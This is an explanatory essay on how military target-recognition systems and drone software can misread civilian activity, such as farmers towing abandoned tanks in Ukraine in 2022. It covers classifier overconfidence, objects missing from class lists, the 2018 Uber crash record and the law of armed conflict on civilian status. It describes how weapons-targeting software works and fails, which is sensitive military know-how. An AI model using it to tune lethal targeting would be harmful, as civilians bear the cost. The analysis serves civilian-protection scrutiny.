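# Unusual civilian activity in war and how target-recognition systems misread it

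## Target recognition and the civilian scenes that trouble it

Automatic target recognition uses software to find objects in sensor data, such as drone video or radar images, and classify each one as, for example, a tank, truck, artillery piece or soldier. Armed forces want it because drones now produce more video than people can watch. A target recogniser is a program that does this, and its class list is the fixed set of categories its developers trained it to report. Civilians in war zones often do things that nobody had in mind when drawing up such a list. They leave in army trucks, carry hunting rifles or haul gas cylinders. In 2022 some Ukrainian farmers towed away abandoned Russian tanks with their tractors.

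In that last scene, a drone overhead would see a tractor towing a tank by cable along a country road. A recogniser might well report "tank", with coordinates, a heading and a high confidence score, which is the number the software attaches to a label. The label would be correct, but it would not establish whether anyone may lawfully fire at the tank or the farmer. That depends on status, meaning whether the law protects a person or object from attack. Misidentification means taking a civilian person or object for a lawful target, which differs from harming civilians who happen to be near a real target. In most documented cases, a person watching video made the mistake. Evidence about software comes mainly from tests and from the way engineers build it.

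### From sensor to label

A target-recognition system can use only the detail its sensor captures. A vehicle that fills the frame of a camera on the ground may be a small patch of pixels in an image from a high-flying drone, and a tow cable may not show at all.

Radar researchers have described the next steps in most detail. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the classic design to a system that Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, proposed in 1993. Its pre-screening stage quickly scans a large image, discards ground that plainly holds no target and keeps a set of candidate regions. A discrimination stage analyses those regions more closely to separate real targets from false alarms caused by natural clutter. A classification stage then measures features of whatever remains, such as its outline or its pattern of radar reflections,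 and assigns a category, sometimes down to the exact model. The clutter in this account is natural, but a farm tractor is metal and the size of a vehicle, so it may well pass both filters and reach the classification stage, where the software has to assign it a category.

Many camera systems now find and name objects in one step. The YOLO family of detectors, for example, uses a single neural network to predict both the boxes around objects and the class probabilities. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested six versions of YOLO and two detectors of another design on 80 military videos from France and Norway. The footage showed people, tanks, infantry fighting vehicles, howitzers, cars and vans. None of the models had been trained on military footage. The best approached 30% average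 precision, a score that falls when a model misses objects or reports ones that are not there. Every model had trouble with small objects seen from the air. The researchers concluded that developers still need military training data. The result shows how far ordinary public software falls short, but it is no guide to a fielded system trained on such data.

Tracking follows classification. A detector working frame by frame will report the same tank hundreds of times in a minute of video, and *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (2025) argues that single-frame detections often give an intelligence officer nothing to act on. Tracking software links the detections as one object with a position and a direction. The output then goes to a person as an alert or to a weapon as a target to steer towards.

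On the country road, these steps could produce two tracks moving at the same speed, one of them labeled a tank. To a commander reading a map, a moving tank looks like a working tank. The map doesn't show that the tractor is pulling it, because a list of object names has no entry for a relation between two objects. A person watching the video can see this at a glance. Engine heat is another clue. The Skydio X10D, an American reconnaissance drone in Ukrainian service, has a thermal camera that helps an operator judge whether a vehicle ran recently or stands abandoned, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. A tank moving down a road with a cold engine ought to look odd, but the operator has to infer that it is being towed.

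### What is on a class list

The Saker Scout, a Ukrainian quadcopter, is a well-known example. Ukraine's defence ministry approved it for the army in early September 2023 (Euromaidan Press, 2023). Its developers said it could recognise 64 types of "military object", and DroneXL (2023) lists tanks and personnel carriers among them. Its maker, Saker, started in 2021 with AI for small businesses, including drones for crop protection.

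According to the ministry's description in Militarnyi's *Drones with artificial intelligence will perform combat missions*, the software recognises enemy equipment, even under camouflage, records the coordinates and sends them to a command post for a decision. The ministry added that this "eliminates the risks of human error", because an operator's eye cannot catch every nuance. This claim is about targets that a tired operator overlooks, and it does not apply when the software correctly recognises a tank that a farmer is towing.

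The public accounts of Saker leave open whether any of its 64 object types fits a tractor, which matters more here than the length of the list. Developers issue updates that add particular objects or vehicles, according to Robophilosophy's *Autonomously Attacking Drones*, which summarises a *Forbes* report. Other companies work the same way, and Militarnyi's *Tracks and EW* describes one update that expanded a Ukrainian-Estonian model from mainly heavy equipment to more than 30 object types. Between updates, the list stays the same even if something that isn't on it appears on the road.

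MSTAR, the standard public collection of radar images for target-recognition research, has eleven types of object in the version that *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) uses. Eight are armoured fighting vehicles or self-propelled guns. The others are a truck, a bulldozer and a simple geometric test object, so the collection has no car, van, bus or farm tractor. Each type is represented by a single example, which appears in the training images at a viewing angle of 17 degrees and in the test images at 15 degrees. A high score on this test shows that software can tell these eleven objects apart, but gives almost no information about how it would classify anything else.

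Because their models had been trained on civilian photographs, Liezenga and colleagues put every vehicle, from T-72 tanks to family cars, in a single class called "vehicle". A model scored the same for drawing a box around a van as around a howitzer. This is a sensible way to test whether software can find vehicles, but it doesn't test whether the software can tell civilian vehicles from military ones.

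Under both ways of scoring, the examiners compare the software's label with the object. If the object is a tank and the software reports "tank", the result counts as a success, no matter who is moving the tank or why.

### Alerting, locking on and selecting

What a wrong or misleading label costs depends on the job the recogniser does.

Target-recognition software often serves to alert an analyst. Ukraine's VEZHA system streams live drone video to headquarters, and its software ranks the streams by how much seems to be happening in them. According to a CSIS study covering events up to December 2024, human operators still did most of the classifying and logging. An analyst who opens the stream from the country road will see the tractor. But the analyst may see only a marker on a map, or may watch the video already expecting a tank.

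Another kind of software locks on to a target that a person has chosen. With VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system, the pilot flies the drone to the area, finds the target on a video feed, confirms it by eye and switches on the lock. The drone then completes its attack without further input, which lets it hit moving vehicles even when jamming cuts the radio link. Because the pilot identifies the target, the drone will pursue a civilian car if the pilot has mistaken it for a military one. The pilot can still nudge the drone's path while the link holds, but once jamming cuts it, a pilot who notices the mistake cannot correct it.

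In the remaining use, the software selects the target itself. US policy defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The Saker Scout has such a mode alongside manual flight and reconnaissance. According to The Decoder's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered autonomous attack drone*, the company confirmed tests of this mode "on a small scale". The article also relays a *New Scientist* report that the drone attacks only objects such as tanks, never people, although an explosion could kill people nearby. An attack on a tank could therefore kill a farmer driving a few metres ahead of it.

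CSIS found that Ukrainian systems in 2024 typically did not carry out the whole sequence of finding, selecting and engaging targets on their own. By 2026 there were reports of greater autonomy. Small Wars Journal (2026) discusses a test in which ten drones reportedly cut their communications link, searched for targets and struck them without human involvement in the final decision. The claim originates with a figure in Ukraine's defence industry.

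A drone can use the same list of object classes whether it is finding targets for human pilots or attacking autonomously. DroneXL reports that when the Saker Scout finds targets for pilots of other drones, those pilots verify each target and attack manually. In autonomous mode, the same label can lead directly to a strike.

### Why appearance does not settle status

The main legal rules for wars between states are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. In the text published by the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, Article 50 defines a civilian as anyone outside the armed forces and a few related categories. If there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, an attacker must consider them one. Under Article 51, civilians keep their protection "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities".

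Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it meets two conditions. It must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Of the four properties, nature is the easiest to judge from camera images, since an object such as a tank can be recognised by its appearance. Purpose is harder to judge because it concerns how the object will be used later, and use is harder because it can change within hours.

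Article 52's rule for cases of doubt is narrower than the one for people. An attacker who is in doubt must presume that objects "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as a house or a school, are in civilian use. This presumption covers a tractor but not a tank, even one that is only being towed.

The treaty does not define direct participation in hostilities. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a definition in the ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009), with three tests that an act must pass together:

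- The act is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or things.
- The harm follows directly, in one causal step, from the act or from a military operation of which the act is an integral part.
- The design of the act is to support one side by harming the other.

The guidance is the ICRC's own interpretation and does not bind states. The experts it consulted disagreed on some points, but the guidance is still the most detailed available for a case like the tractor.

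A farmer who drags a tank home for scrap would seem to stay protected, because the guidance lists stealing military equipment for private use among acts that fail the last test. A farmer who takes a tank from the enemy to give to the local army might lose protection for as long as the tow lasts, even though the two journeys look identical from the air. Denying an adversary the use of its equipment is enough to pass the harm test, and giving the tank to the army also helps one side against the other.

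Whatever the farmer's motives, destroying the tank may well offer a definite military advantage if the other army is about to repair and reuse it. The guidance includes a similar case, in which a civilian drives ammunition from a factory to a port. The truck is a lawful target but the driver is not, so anyone planning to hit the truck must count the driver's probable death when judging whether the attack would be disproportionate. A single image can therefore show a lawful target and a protected person a few metres apart.

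Conduct can also change a person's status without any visible sign. Ukrainians can report incoming missiles and drones through a phone app called ePPO, and the Lieber Institute's *Are Civilians Reporting With Cell Phones Directly Participating in Hostilities?* concludes that doing so sometimes counts as direct participation. A camera would show only a person holding a phone. Conversely, Article 65 of the Protocol lets civil defence workers carry light personal weapons for self-defence or to keep order without losing their protection, so a correct report of "person with weapon" may describe someone it is unlawful to attack.

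Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify the target, and someone must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. A confidence score is a poor substitute for this check because it measures how well the pixels match a class. A system can give an object a score of 0.97 for "tank" even when there is complete doubt about who is using it and for what, which is the doubt that matters legally.

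### Four ways of going wrong

A recogniser, or a person relying on one, can go wrong over civilians in at least four ways.

Target-recognition software can correctly identify a tank or an army truck and still lead to a wrong conclusion when civilians are towing the vehicle or riding in it. Better classification will not help, because the label doesn't show how the vehicle is being used.

The software, or the person at the screen, may mislabel a length of pipe or a gas cylinder as a weapon because it looks like one. Sharper sensors and more varied training images can reduce this error.

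An observer can mistake ordinary behaviour for hostile action even when every object in the scene is correctly labelled. The ICRC's guidance gives the example of fleeing civilians who block a road to a strategically important area. They may delay an army's advance, but they are not taking part in the fighting. Someone who sees only a crowd forming across a supply route could easily think they are.

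ZIR, a Ukrainian targeting module, can identify "civilian automobiles" and minivans, and CSIS lists both among the module's target types, alongside tanks and artillery. A developer might include cars so that the software can tell them from armoured vehicles, or because soldiers drive them too. In the second case, a family in a minivan can become a candidate for attack even though the software has labelled the vehicle correctly.

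## What a fixed list of classes does with something that is not on it

If a recogniser's class list has no entry for tractors, it must either label a tractor it detects on a country road as something else or leave it out of the report. Which of these happens depends largely on how the last stage of the software turns its evidence into a label.

### Confidence is a share among the listed classes

Many recognisers end in a closed-set classifier, which must give every input one of its listed classes. A neural network of this kind first computes a raw score for each class, which can be positive or negative and tends to rise as the image looks more like the training examples for that class. A formula called softmax then converts the raw scores into shares that add up to one. For class i with raw score zᵢ, on a list of n classes, the share is

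pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

where exp(z) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. The largest share usually serves as the confidence score.

Suppose a recogniser has three classes: tank, truck and car. In this invented example, a clear picture of a tank produces raw scores of 6, 3 and 1. Their exponentials are about 403, 20 and 2.7, which add up to 426, so "tank" gets 403/426, or 95%. When the camera passes over the tractor, the evidence for every class is weak, with scores of 1, -1 and -2. The exponentials are 2.72, 0.37 and 0.14, which add up to 3.22, so "tank" still gets 84%. If the software alerts an analyst at 80% or more, both images trigger an alert.

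This happens because softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores. Subtracting 5 from each of the first set gives 1, -2 and -4, which leaves the share for "tank" unchanged even though the evidence for every class is much weaker. The totals, 426 and 3.22, gave some indication that the tractor resembled nothing on the list, but dividing by the total removes it, so some methods for rejecting unknown objects go back to the raw scores. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) describes softmax confidence as a relative score. It shows which listed class fits best, but not whether any of them fits at all.

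Weak evidence can lead to a confident wrong label, and so can a close resemblance to a listed class. A tracked excavator, with its hull-like body and long arm, might well produce a strong raw score for "tank". Chen and colleagues call an object a near-known unknown if it belongs to no listed class but is so like one that the classifier accepts it with high confidence. They tested this on photographs of aircraft, with 50 variants on the list and 50 left off it. Of the photographs of unlisted variants that the classifier had labelled with at least 90% confidence, 87% got past a standard confidence threshold, even though that threshold was strict enough to reject almost half the photographs of listed variants.

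False acceptance was less common with an older image encoder, the part of the network that turns a picture into measurable features. The rate was 48% with that encoder. The newer encoder raised it, but also raised the proportion of listed aircraft that the system accepted and named correctly from 10% to 50%. The false acceptance rates cover only unlisted objects that already had high confidence. In a similar test on birds, the threshold let through 44% of the high-confidence unlisted birds but 16% of all unlisted birds. The high-confidence cases matter most in practice because an analyst is least likely to check them.

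A score close to 1 is also less remarkable than it looks. *ADS-C* (2026) reports that networks trained on a standard set of small photographs in ten classes had a median top share above 0.99999. For a network like that, 0.97 would be a fairly low score. All the photographs belonged to listed classes, so the figure doesn't measure errors on unlisted objects, but it suggests that people should be wary of reading confidence scores as ordinary probabilities.

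Software can sometimes withhold a label from an unfamiliar image instead of making a confident mistake. *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026) describes civilian software that gives no label when its confidence is too low. On 311 images from an instrumented bicycle, a source it had not trained on, the software declined to label 25% of minivans, up from 2.4% on familiar images, and wrong labels rose very little, as they should with a confidence threshold. But minivans were on its list of classes, and only the setting was new. A threshold helps when an unfamiliar image lowers the top class's share, which the excavator may not do.

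### When everything else is background

Detectors that draw boxes around objects often score each class separately. A common formula is 1/(1 + exp(-z)), which turns each raw score z into a number between 0 and 1. If the tractor produces raw scores of -3, -4 and -5 for tank, truck and car, the results are about 5%, 2% and 1%. All three fall below any sensible threshold, so the detector draws no box. Softmax would give "tank" 67% from the same raw scores. Other detectors keep softmax but add a class for background, with much the same effect.

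On the country road, such a detector would mark the tank but not the tractor or the farmer driving it. Anyone planning a strike from the map would see a tank on an empty road and estimate zero civilian deaths. An omission is also harder to catch than a wrong label, because there is no box to lead a reviewer to the image. A reviewer who doubts a "truck" label can open the image and see that the object is a tractor.

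Omissions of this kind are common in tests on civilian images. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) examined a benchmark for testing detectors on unlisted objects. A detector trained on driving scenes found nothing in 59% of the images in one collection, and one trained on 20 everyday classes found nothing in 27% to 36%, depending on the collection. The benchmark's usual measures covered only the boxes a detector had drawn, so images in which it found nothing did not lower its score.

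Montoya and colleagues then sorted the unlisted objects by how much they resembled the listed ones. Detectors located the similar objects more easily but also mistook them for listed classes more often, and they tended to miss the dissimilar ones. *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* (2024) illustrates the first error with detectors that had no class for giraffes and labelled a giraffe as a cow, sheep, dog or horse. If the same holds for military class lists, a detector is more likely to label an excavator as a tank and to miss a family with a handcart.

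Open-vocabulary detectors let users type in class names as they go, so "tractor" can join the list without retraining. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) tested several on images from above, scoring them with F1, which reaches 1 only if a detector finds every object and raises no false alarms. One of the better models scored 0.53 on clear images of separate objects but only 0.12 on densely packed scenes. Rewording the class names did not close the gap. The models had learned to recognise things from the side, by features such as car wheels, which are not visible from directly above. Even with a better detector, someone would still have to think of adding "tractor" before the farmer set out.

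### Labels that flip between frames

In video, the label can also change from one frame to the next. When no listed class fits well, the top two raw scores may be almost equal, and a small change in angle or light can reverse them. Scores of 1.2 for tank, 1.1 for truck and -1 for car give "tank" 50% and "truck" 45%. If the first two scores swap in the next frame, the label becomes "truck", and anything that relies on it gets different information even though the tractor has not changed.

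In the best-documented case, a test car running Uber's self-driving software struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The software was responsible for recognising objects, and a human operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and intervene. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US transport accident investigators, describes what the software recorded.

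| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
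| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software had four labels to choose from: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other". It never chose "pedestrian" for the person walking a bicycle. Walking a bicycle is ordinary, but the list had no specific class for it.

The changing labels contributed much to the failure because the software used an object's label, together with its earlier positions, to predict where it was going. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using those positions. It also assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane, and that anything labelled "other" was standing still. The sensors followed the woman for more than five seconds as she walked steadily across the road, but the software kept restarting its prediction, and until the last moments it predicted that she was either motionless or moving along the next lane.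 It might have predicted that she would cross if it had labelled her a pedestrian and kept that label.

The software placed her in the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to guard against false alarms. The car was still travelling at 39 miles an hour when the operator took the wheel, an instant before the crash.

The NTSB named as the probable cause the inattention of the operator, who had been looking at her phone, and listed Uber's poor safety practices among the contributing factors. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The labels were one failure among several. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that the new version would have identified the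 pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before impact. That is Uber's own estimate, but it suggests that much of the problem could be fixed.

Uber's list had an "other" class for objects that fitted nowhere else, but it didn't help, because the next piece of software treated those objects as harmless unless they were directly in the way. A military recogniser with an "unknown" class could fail in the same way if the map hides unknown objects to reduce clutter.

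Drone software that discards an object's history whenever its label changes would split the tractor's journey into fragments, and a commander might see several brief tracks and take them for different vehicles. A developer can prevent this by making the tracker keep the most common label across frames. If the classifier labels the tractor "truck" in 60 frames out of 100 and "tank" in the other 40, the map will show a truck throughout. That label is still wrong, and because it stays the same, it looks more reliable than the frame-by-frame labels it is based on.

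### Why training data never covers a war

The training images for each class on a list show the objects in only some of the conditions in which they can appear. For example, a list may include tanks even though no training image shows one behind a tractor.

In October 2020 the sensor company FLIR showed video from its Skyraider drone while an executive described software that could tell armed people from unarmed ones and military vehicles from civilian ones. Breaking Defense's *Industry Starts Work On Weapons That Can See; Autonomy Comes Next* reports that the software briefly put the same box around a tree as around a person walking a few feet away. One error in a demonstration is weak evidence of how often the software failed, but it is an example of a recogniser giving a listed label to something outside its list. In the same article, Patrick Biltgen of the defence contractor Perspecta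 points out that many algorithms deliberately discard unusual data. He asks whether developers should favour it instead, since in a war "we're almost certain to see weird things we've never seen before".

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) gave the problem a fuller treatment the following year. Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, argues that an autonomous system works as intended only if the data it collects are complete, relevant, accurate and in line with the data its developers used. A companion overview, Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, lists the four most common ways in which this breaks down:

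- The data are incomplete, as when trees hide the tow cable.
- The data are of low quality, for example because of fog or a poor video link.
- The data are false, perhaps because an enemy has set out decoys.
- The conditions of use differ from those in which the developers trained and tested the system.

(The examples are illustrations, not UNIDIR's own.) The tractor belongs under the last heading. Collecting data more carefully cannot fully remove that problem, because developers train and test on a finite sample and a battlefield will always contain more variety. War also makes the sample hard to enlarge. UNIDIR's *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes good, varied and relevant real-world data as scarce.

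Holland Michel calls the result a "known unknown" because everyone can be sure that the system will fail at some point, but nobody can say in advance how. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives the example of an infrared sensor that registers the heat of several radiators close together, which software mistakes for people. Soldiers would know to look out for this error if testers had found it, but otherwise they would have no reason to doubt the report until after the shooting.

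The argument has a legal consequence that Spazian and colleagues call a paradox. It may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for a particular failure that nobody could have anticipated, but anyone who fields such a system knows that it will fail somehow, and this may be enough to make harm foreseeable. In UNIDIR (2021), the press release for the report, Holland Michel calls the failures of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". Holland Michel infers this from how the systems work and gives no failure rate. The risk must also depend on the task, and Spazian and colleagues accept that limited autonomy for specific tasks under specific conditions could be workable and lawful.

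Later in 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental target recogniser that was overconfident. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One article, it had worked well on images of a single missile seen at a slant. Testers then gave it images from a different sensor, showing several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its confidence stood at 90%. He blamed the training data. The software had been built to find this kind of object, and only the view was new. The account rests on Simpson's remarks rather than published results.

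Recent radar research makes the drop in accuracy easy to believe. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained networks to tell apart 40 types of civilian vehicle, then tested them at angles missing from the training images. Networks trained at a single angle were right 83% to 89% of the time at that angle. Average accuracy fell to 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. These figures support the drop in accuracy in Simpson's story, but they don't test the 90% confidence because they measure only accuracy.

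Changing the surroundings lowered accuracy even more. Shaya's network was right 96.8% of the time on new images from the two simple landscapes where it had trained, but only 22.8% of the time in factory, urban and woodland scenes. Part of the reason is that it had learned the ground as well as the vehicles. When Shaya blanked out everything except the vehicle in both training and testing, accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8%. Relying on the ground also inflates results on MSTAR, the standard radar collection. A network given only a thin frame of ground, with the vehicle blanked out, still identified which of ten vehicles was present 73% of the time.

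A model that classifies vehicles well in some footage of a war can do much worse in other footage of the same war. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, reports a test on 289 pictures of vehicles cut from three public videos from Ukraine. A general-purpose model that matches images to class names classified the vehicles by type, with 81% accuracy on one video, 88% on another and 45% on the third. The researchers link the differences to video quality.

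According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cites, Maven, the US military's main AI targeting platform, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has probably improved since. Like the other results, these figures measure accuracy, and there is still very little public evidence on how confident military recognisers are when they are wrong.

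Developers can narrow the gap if they have some images from the conditions of use. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues at US Navy and Air Force laboratories trained networks on simulated radar images of ten types of vehicle and tested them on real images. Average accuracy across the classes ranged from 11% to 26%. Adding heavy random noise to the training images raised it to between 73% and 92%, but the researchers chose the amount of noise by checking the results against real images of the same vehicles. Developers cannot tune a recogniser this way for a scene that nobody has thought of, and Rainey and colleagues say that developers cannot predict or collect in advance the data a model will encounter.

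Many self-driving car failures have surprised developers, even though their companies can test on public roads every day. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI*, sorted crashes in California in 2023 into four types. About half seemed to involve cars braking for obstacles that did not exist, and another third followed unexpected actions by other people. Cummings says developers had anticipated neither type, and that both emerged only after the cars were on the road. The figures are three years old and cover one state, but armies have fewer chances than car companies to learn from ordinary use before a mistake can kill someone.

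Collecting more data can also make some errors worse. In another of Shaya's experiments, all but a few vehicle types had training images at the test angle. Accuracy on those few was lower than when no type had such images, falling from 22.4% to 9.0% at a 45-degree gap between training and test angles. The network mislabelled most of their images as types that had training images at the test angle. All these vehicles were on the list, so the experiment is only a partial guide to unlisted ones. Still, if an army updates its recogniser with thousands of new drone images of tanks and none of tractors, the recogniser may label more tractors as tanks.

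## Military vehicles and buildings in civilian use

In 2022, a tractor driver named Vitaliy Denysenko pulled a vehicle out of a field at Mala Rogan, a Ukrainian village about 30 kilometres from the Russian border. He had found it there after Russian troops abandoned it in a hasty withdrawal at the end of March. Moving it took two tractors, after the military had cleared the field of mines, according to Briefly News' *Tug-of-war*, an AFP report. Denysenko then gave the vehicle to the Ukrainian army. More training images would not have helped much in this case, because a recognition system could have labelled the vehicle correctly throughout and anyone who took the label to mean an enemy vehicle on the move would have been wrong.

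This vehicle was an MT-LB, a tracked armoured carrier from the 1970s, although the popular story is about tanks. Denysenko later towed it around the field again for reporters and a cheering crowd, on the day the postal service launched a stamp about the farmers. From the air, the carrier with people on foot around it would have looked like one whose infantry had just climbed out.

Other civilians took vehicles much closer to the fighting. On 1 March 2022, Viktor Kychuk and some friends took a T-80 tank in Slatyne, 13 kilometres from Russia, while shells were falling. He sent the region's military head a video of them riding away on it. He also told AFP that a local team had cut the wiring out of abandoned equipment and smashed its optics. A drone operator who saw several people bent over a stationary tank with tools could easily have mistaken them for its crew making repairs.

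The War Zone's *Ukrainians Citizens Are Taking It Upon Themselves To Capture Russian Military Vehicles* collected clips from the first days of the invasion. One shows a tractor towing a Strela-10 air-defence vehicle, and another shows two tractors pulling a Tor-M2, a larger air-defence system. Very little was known about the drivers. Some may have acted on their own initiative and others for the army, which may have borrowed tractors to free its own vehicles for other work. Neither source reports an attack on a tow, so the danger from target-recognition systems is inferred from how they work.

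### How a tow can look like a convoy

Suppose a drone films the tow at Mala Rogan, and its software has classes for tanks, armoured carriers, trucks and artillery. The software correctly labels the MT-LB "armoured carrier". If it treats the two tractors as background, the map shows a lone armoured carrier driving across the countryside. If it labels both tractors "truck", the map shows two trucks leading an armoured carrier, which looks like a small military convoy. The second result may be more dangerous, because the two wrong labels make it easier to believe that the carrier is a threat.

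Like the towed tank on the country road, the carrier would appear on the map to be moving under its own power. A program that ranks moving vehicles above parked ones would have that assumption built in, so no one would have to make it at the time.

A developer could try to detect towing from how the vehicles move. Two vehicles joined by a short cable start and stop almost together and stay a few metres apart, whereas the gaps between vehicles in a convoy grow and shrink. Software could flag any armoured vehicle that follows another vehicle this closely for several minutes. This would work only if the system had tracked the tractor separately, and it would also flag soldiers towing their own broken-down vehicles. The flag would prompt an analyst to open the video, where the tractor is obvious.

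Kychuk's tank would have been harder to recognise as being in civilian use. If the group drove it off under its own power, there was no tractor or cable to see, and the engine would have looked warm to a thermal camera. People riding on top would not have shown that it was in civilian hands, since soldiers ride on tanks too. The War Zone also describes a video in which a Russian mechanic shows viewers how to start an abandoned BTR, a wheeled armoured carrier. A better camera would probably do little to help a system recognise that a civilian is driving a military vehicle.

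The label also does not identify which army the vehicle belongs to. Russia and Ukraine use much of the same equipment, and The War Zone warned of a "very real risk" that someone would mistake a vehicle in civilian hands for a Russian-operated one. A farmer bringing an MT-LB to Ukrainian lines might therefore have been in most danger from Ukrainian troops. Ukrainian command had warned that Russian forces might try to infiltrate in captured Ukrainian vehicles flying Ukrainian flags, so even a flag on the tractor would not have proved that the farmer was friendly.

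Recognition systems could also have mislabelled some of the abandoned vehicles. One clip, apparently from the Sumy region, shows a tractor with a UR-77, which clears mines by firing a line of explosives across them. The UR-77 uses the chassis of the 2S1, a self-propelled gun. A system whose categories include the 2S1 but not the UR-77 could well label the vehicle as artillery with high confidence.

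### Who may fire at the tow

Whether an attack on the tow would be lawful depends partly on who is attacking.

A captured carrier on its way to the Ukrainian army is probably a lawful target for Russian forces, since Ukraine could repair it and use it against them. The legal case for attacking it is weaker if a villager is dragging it home for scrap, but a Russian drone crew that could not tell who was taking it might reasonably expect the army to end up with it.

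If a Ukrainian crew made the same attack because they believed Russians were driving the vehicle, they would destroy something their own side was about to receive and gain no military advantage. They would have made an honest mistake, and whether they had also broken the law would depend largely on what they could have checked first.

The farmer, Denysenko, has a strong claim to have remained a protected civilian, though this depends on the details of the tow. The Russian troops had left Mala Rogan and the military had already demined the field, so Denysenko took nothing that Russia could readily have recovered. The delivery added to Ukraine's stock of equipment, but under the ICRC's guidance, acts that merely build up one side's capacity to fight are not direct participation in hostilities.

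The people at Slatyne have a weaker claim to civilian protection. They were near the front and under shelling, so wrecking a tank's optics or driving it away could directly deprive Russian forces of a vehicle they might have come back for. The guidance similarly distinguishes a civilian who drives ammunition to a port from one who delivers it to a firing position at the front, who would almost certainly lose protection. Even so, a farmer who tows a tank under fire one day is protected again when he is ploughing the next.

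A drone crew will rarely know any of this. Because people are presumed to be civilians when their status is in doubt, an attacker who sees the farmer should usually treat them as a civilian beside a possible military target.

The rule of proportionality in Articles 51 and 57 forbids an attack even on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Misreading the tow distorts both sides of this comparison in ways that make an attack look more justified. A crewed tank heading for the front may be an urgent threat, but a towed one cannot move by itself and may not be able to fire. A map that shows a moving tank and no tractor therefore exaggerates the advantage and leaves out the tractor driver who would die.

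An attacker who saw that a farmer was towing the tank would usually have time to wait until the farmer had unhitched it and driven off, because towing is slow. Article 57 requires all feasible precautions to avoid or at least minimise civilian deaths, so an attack can be unlawful because nobody noticed the farmer, even when "tank" is the right label and the tank is a lawful target. Noticing the farmer would not guarantee the farmer's safety, though. The law doesn't specify how many civilian deaths destroying a tank can justify, and some commanders would judge that stopping one from returning to battle justified one death.

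### Civilians inside the vehicle

Unlike a farmer on a tractor, a family that soldiers drive away from the front in a covered truck is hidden from the camera. The label "army truck" is then a complete and accurate description of everything the camera shows. An attacker who knew only this label would leave out the family's probable deaths, which anyone who knew about the family would have to count.

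Under Article 58, armies should try to move civilians under their control away from military targets, but an army with no buses may have to carry them in vehicles that are themselves military targets. Marking the vehicles could help, but an enemy might suspect a trick, and a target-recognition system would recognise the marking only if its developers had trained it to. The same problem affects armoured ambulances, which the Geneva Conventions protect while they do only medical work. Software with a class for armoured carriers but none for the red cross would report them as carriers.

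Ground robots could make the error worse. Suppose soldiers send a remote-controlled ground vehicle to fetch an injured civilian. A recogniser might correctly label the vehicle "uncrewed", and an analyst could take that to mean that destroying it would kill no one.

If a farmer buys a surplus army truck and uses it to haul grain, the truck no longer contributes to military action and is no more a lawful target than any other farm truck. But it may still be identical to the military trucks in a recognition system's training images. Article 52's presumption of civilian use may not help much, since the truck doesn't look like a civilian object.

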